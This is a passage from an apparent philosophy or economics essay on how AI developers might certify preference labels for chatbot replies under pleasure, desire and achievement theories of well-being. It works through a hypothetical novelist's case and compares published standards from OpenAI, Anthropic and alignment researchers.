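- After F, she has seven lonely months of revision, each worth −1, and five months in a job she loves, each worth 4. The total is 13. She has a much better manuscript and a new skill, but has stopped writing.
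- After F+, the year is the same as after F, except that she also deletes the repeated paragraph, which takes a minute and spares her some embarrassment.
- After H, she discovers the fraud within a month and then carries on as she would have after E. The total is 14, she has lost $3,000, and her second novel is a little shorter.

Suppose also that before the conversation, Ana most wanted to keep writing novels, though she also wanted her first one to be good. A pleasure theorist adds up the units of pleasure. A desire theorist asks how well each year satisfies the desires Ana had before the conversation. An achievement theorist asks what she completed and how much skill she gained.

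| Pair | Better on the pleasure theory | Better on the desire theory | Better on the achievement theory | Label that survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F+ and F | F+ | F+ | F+ | F+ |
| E and H | E | E | E | E |
| E and F | E | E | F | None |
| H and F | H | H | F | None |

The developer can record F+ as better than F, and E as better than H, without choosing among the theories. How the developer labels E against F depends on that choice. A developer who accepts the desire theory can record E as better than F if they name the theory in the certificate.

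Even though H recommends a fraud, it beats honest criticism on two of the theories because Ana's year turns out nearly the same as it would after E. A developer has excellent reasons to train a chatbot never to write H, including honesty and the losses of other users, but those reasons don't show that H was worse for Ana than F.

The certificate also has to state the facts and the theory precisely. If Ana's second year brings 3 units of pleasure a month after E and 4 a month after F, then over two years E yields 16 + 36 = 52 units and F yields 13 + 48 = 61, so the pleasure theorist switches to F. The name "desire theory" is too vague, because it leaves open whether to count the desires Ana has before the conversation or those she has a year later.

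### Where the theories agree

Certifying the television shopper's label requires much less theory of interests. If she needs 8K and the set lacks it, a pleasure theorist can point to her annoyance, a desire theorist to her unmet requirement, and an achievement theorist to whatever she needed 8K to do. None of them finds a benefit that makes up for the wasted money. Sunstein calls this kind of convergence an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a conclusion while disagreeing or remaining unsure about the fundamental questions. He hopes for such an agreement on a presumption in favor of informed and unbiased choices. Agreement on one shopper's label is a more modest goal and easier to reach.

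The theories agree only because the certificate includes her requirement among the facts. If she enjoyed the set for years without missing 8K, a pleasure theorist would reverse the label.

### What conditional certificates cost

A developer who keeps only the labels that are correct under every theory of interests will have fewer of them. If the developer used people's choices to label what is better under a desire theory, and their expected happiness to label what is better under a pleasure theory, the conflicts that Benjamin and colleagues found would remove about a sixth of the labels. Adding a theory that includes achievement could remove more.

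The labels that survive may also be the least useful. In Ana's case, they compare a reply with a slightly worse version of itself, and most raters could have given them without any philosophy. The developer most needs help with E and F, which lead to different kinds of life.

The labels also depend on which theories are admitted. Adding a theory can remove labels but never create them, just as adding frames can only remove rankings from the unambiguous choice relation. Someone might hold that adversity is good for people because it builds character, and conclude that being defrauded did Ana good. E no longer beats H if we admit this theory, and E beats F if we exclude both it and the achievement theory. A developer could admit only theories with serious defenders, but would have to decide who counts as serious, and people who disliked the resulting labels would have reason to dispute the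 list.

One compromise is to weight the theories. If each theory's ranking counts in proportion to its weight, E beats H whatever the weights are, but E beats F only if the achievement theory has less than half the total weight. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which proposes measuring several dimensions of human flourishing, similarly recommends looking for decisions that stay much the same across plausible weights, and accepts that some options will remain unranked. The paper also argues that relying on preferences alone is no more neutral, because preferences depend on what people already have and on the institutions around them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that weights are arbitrary but choices are not, though people can still disagree about which weights are plausible.

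Agreement among the admitted theories does not prove that a label is right, since all of them could be wrong. The certificate would still be accurate in that case, because it is conditional on one of them being true.

### What AI developers say they are aiming for

AI developers have published standards that bear on users' interests, but these standards seldom name a theory of interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes the company's assistant as a tool for empowering people and says the company aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda.

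These aims are closest to the liberal grounds for deference that Thoma describes, and to Sugden's concern with opportunity. OpenAI can pursue most of them without a theory of well-being. If Ana hasn't said what kind of feedback she wants, the assistant can ask. But the February 2025 version of the Model Spec also allowed the assistant to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. To apply that rule, someone has to know what those interests are, and if they differ from what the user asks for, respecting the user's autonomy isn't enough to identify them.

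Anthropic draws on several theories in its constitution for Claude. It tells Claude to attend to users' immediate desires and final goals, which suits a desire theory. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection", which is close to Ferreira's criterion and to informed preferences. It wants people to feel better off after a conversation, which suits hedonism. It also tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. On this view, flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive, paternalism is disrespectful, and honesty, genuine connection and support for a person's growth show real care.

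That last group of values amounts to a short list of objective goods, chosen because many people already accept them. It resembles Beck's appeal to common beliefs about a good life, and it is probably substantive enough to rule out a chatbot that isolates its users to keep them talking. But it doesn't settle Ana's case, because the encouraging reply (E) led her to new friends and the critical one (F) led her to a new skill, so E is better for connection and F is better for growth. Anthropic also tells Claude not to make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, which is sensible advice for a chatbot but doesn't help a rater choose between the two replies.

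Both companies have at least made their standards available for criticism. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says one reason for publishing is that people need to understand how an AI system treats them in order to question it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev ask economists to open their standards to criticism too. To meet this demand fully, a developer would also have to publish how raters should weigh growth against connection, or say that raters may leave such pairs unranked.

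*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. This would make many labels easier to defend, because a rater can often tell whether a reply was honest, or whether it answered Ana's question, without knowing which year would have been better for her.

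But such a label would record that the chatbot had done its job well, not that Ana was better off. Reply H breaks any reasonable norm for assistants, yet it leads to a better year than F on two of the three theories. The people negotiating the norms would also want to know what kinds of advice tend to be good for users. A hedonist and an achievement theorist among them could readily agree to forbid H but might still disagree about whether an assistant should encourage a hopeful novelist or criticize her.
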